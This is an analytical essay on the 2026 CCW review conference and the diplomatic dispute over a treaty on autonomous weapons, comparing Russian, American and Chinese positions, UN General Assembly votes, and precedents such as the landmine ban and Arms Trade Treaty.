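The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that governments complete a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year (Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the draft in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

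Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it did its main work in closed meetings.

Løvold (2026) describes that work in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he has little sympathy for the objectors. He reports that by Thursday evening delegations had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but few delegates seemed to know what that was.

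The supporters of a treaty then dropped the commitment to a protocol, and after that the presumption that the instrument would become one. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 both had been removed, and the conference ended before five.

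The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized him to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected this was a tactic, but they had no way to check, because a negotiator pretending to have no room to compromise would say the same thing as one who really had none. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

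The UN has published an adopted version of the final document, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises. The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It will report in 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

The new mandate looks less meagre beside the earlier ones. UN documents reproduce those of 2021 (United Nations (2022)) and 2023 (United Nations (2025)).

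| Mandate | What the experts were to do | What they were to work on |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss | Questions about the technology |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate | Possible measures |
| 2023 | Further consider and formulate | Elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | Elaborate | An instrument |

Delegates argued for a night over the verb and chose one that had already appeared in 2021. The last column shows a larger change. For the first time, governments have told the experts to write the instrument, which gives some support to Thöni's claim of a significant achievement. But the experts must agree by consensus on the instrument and on whether to recommend a protocol, so Russia and the United States can each block a binding text again in 2028. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI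 killer robots* (2026).

### Russia's case and its record

Russia's delegate set out his government's position at the September meeting:

- Humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI.
- Nobody has given convincing reasons for preventive bans or new restrictions.
- Autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit.
- Humans must control these weapons, but each state should decide how.
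- The CCW is the best place for the subject, and taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

Nearly every government agrees with the first point, but they disagree about whether general law gives a commander enough guidance. A rule against indiscriminate attacks sets no limit on how long a weapon may search before its operator has to look again. The argument about reducing harm is plausible for a weapon that recognises tanks reliably, but it doesn't justify permitting one whose behaviour nobody can predict. Russia has already accepted one preventive ban by joining the protocol on blinding lasers.

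A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out, as 17 of the convention's 128 members had done with the laser protocol by May 2026. But it may have worried that a protocol from a forum it belongs to would still become the standard for judging its conduct in Ukraine. Russian forces were using drones there every day when the conference met, so a Russian diplomat had good reason to refuse any text that critics could apply immediately.

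Russia supports binding rules on some subjects. It started the talks that led to the UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024. It also says that states need a treaty to fill gaps in existing law on cyberspace, but it argues that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. The United States argues that existing law is enough for both.

Both Russia and Western countries have used their power to block. In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document of a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. The United States, Britain and Canada had blocked the final document of the previous conference, in 2015, in a dispute over a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East. But diplomats at the November talks told the Guardian that the Russians had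 obstructed deliberately while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*.

### American and Chinese positions

The American paper of 4 November gave practical reasons for a non-binding document. Governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The paper also said that autonomous functions can make war safer for civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The Montreal Protocol weakens the argument about revision, because it let parties tighten binding limits at a meeting. Governments can also apply a treaty's terms before ratifying it.

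The Biden administration did not want a new treaty either, so American policy has changed less since 2024 than its votes at the UN suggest. The United States now supports a detailed text on human control and has proposed that states share how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, which would help build confidence between them. It told the November conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that week, but it still would not commit to a protocol.

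China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any existing weapon would qualify. In September 2026 its delegate asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3 reports that by November China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

If that report is right, China has moved closer to the majority than either of its rivals. But China took little risk, because everyone expected Russia to object. A Chinese draft that covered weapons its army plans to use would be a much more reliable sign of change.

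### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so no country has a veto there. Its resolutions on weapons do not bind anyone, but they put each government's position on record.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | US | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
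| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The American position shifted partly because the texts changed. The 2023 resolution asked for a report on governments' views, and the 2024 one arranged consultations in New York. The October 2026 text called on CCW members to advance to negotiations, which was harder to support for a government that didn't want a treaty. North Korea, Israel and Belarus joined Russia and the United States in voting against it.

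None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution on nuclear command, although Biden and Xi had made their statement on human control a year earlier. The resolution went further than that statement because it covered command, control and communications as a whole. Accepting it could also have led countries without nuclear weapons to discuss the nuclear states' command systems regularly. The 118 votes in favour show that much of the rest of the world is worried, but negotiators cannot use the resolution as a text that a nuclear power has accepted.

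### Leaving the forum

After the November conference, some observers and former military officers said states should be prepared to start a new process elsewhere, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Governments did this with landmines. In May 1996 CCW members agreed on a revised protocol that still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

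The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the conference refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

More than 160 countries eventually joined the mine ban treaty, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaigners' annual count of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which hardly used the mines after 1991.

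Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine showed the limits of this approach. Russian forces laid mines in large numbers, and in November 2024 the United States decided to supply mines to Ukraine. Recorded casualties worldwide passed 6,000 that year. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because they were no longer willing to do without a weapon that Russia, a threatening neighbour, had kept.

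Supporters of a blocked treaty can also take it to a forum that decides by majority vote, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. Because diplomats had negotiated the text with the major powers present, it contained terms that some of them could accept, and China joined in 2020.

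### A strong treaty without the main powers, or a weak text with them

Supporters of a separate treaty argue that a majority should not let one government decide how much protection civilians get. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include the two bans the ICRC wants. Its members would have to change their own weapons, their training and probably their exports, and arms companies would lose customers for prohibited weapons. The treaty might also influence states that don't join, as the landmine ban did. During the 2025 talks, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

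Opponents reply that the landmine ban is a poor guide because mines were cheap and old, and rich armies could manage without them. The main powers expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave out many of the most important companies and armies, and its members might withdraw when they felt threatened. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding text, so they might stay out too.

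Support for leaving the CCW is also smaller than the 163 votes suggest, because that resolution asked for negotiations inside it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions.

A weak agreement can cover more weapons than a strong treaty if the countries with the largest arsenals stay out of the treaty. Many countries banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, in a 2008 treaty that the United States and other large holders did not join. In 2011 these holders supported a CCW protocol that would have prohibited only cluster munitions made before 1980. American officials said it would still have ruled out more than two million of their own weapons. About 50 states that wanted the stronger rule blocked the protocol, objecting that it would give legal approval to newer cluster munitions. As a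 result, the large holders kept the right to use older weapons they had been ready to give up.

For autonomous weapons, the better course is to stay in the CCW until 2028 while preparing to leave. The existing elements already contain limits on area, time and targets that Russia and the United States have accepted in some form, and two more years of talks could make them more specific. But the majority should say now that it will take the best available text to the General Assembly if one state blocks it in 2028. Russia calls other forums counterproductive, which suggests it would rather keep the talks where it has a veto. A believable threat to leave gives Russia a reason to accept more in Geneva, because it could be outvoted in the General Assembly.

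The same threat to make a treaty without the blocking state would achieve almost nothing on nuclear command. A treaty on autonomous weapons would change what its members buy and use even if the three rivals stayed out. But countries without nuclear weapons have no launch systems to change, so even a strong treaty on nuclear command would not put any more warheads under human control if the nuclear powers stayed out.
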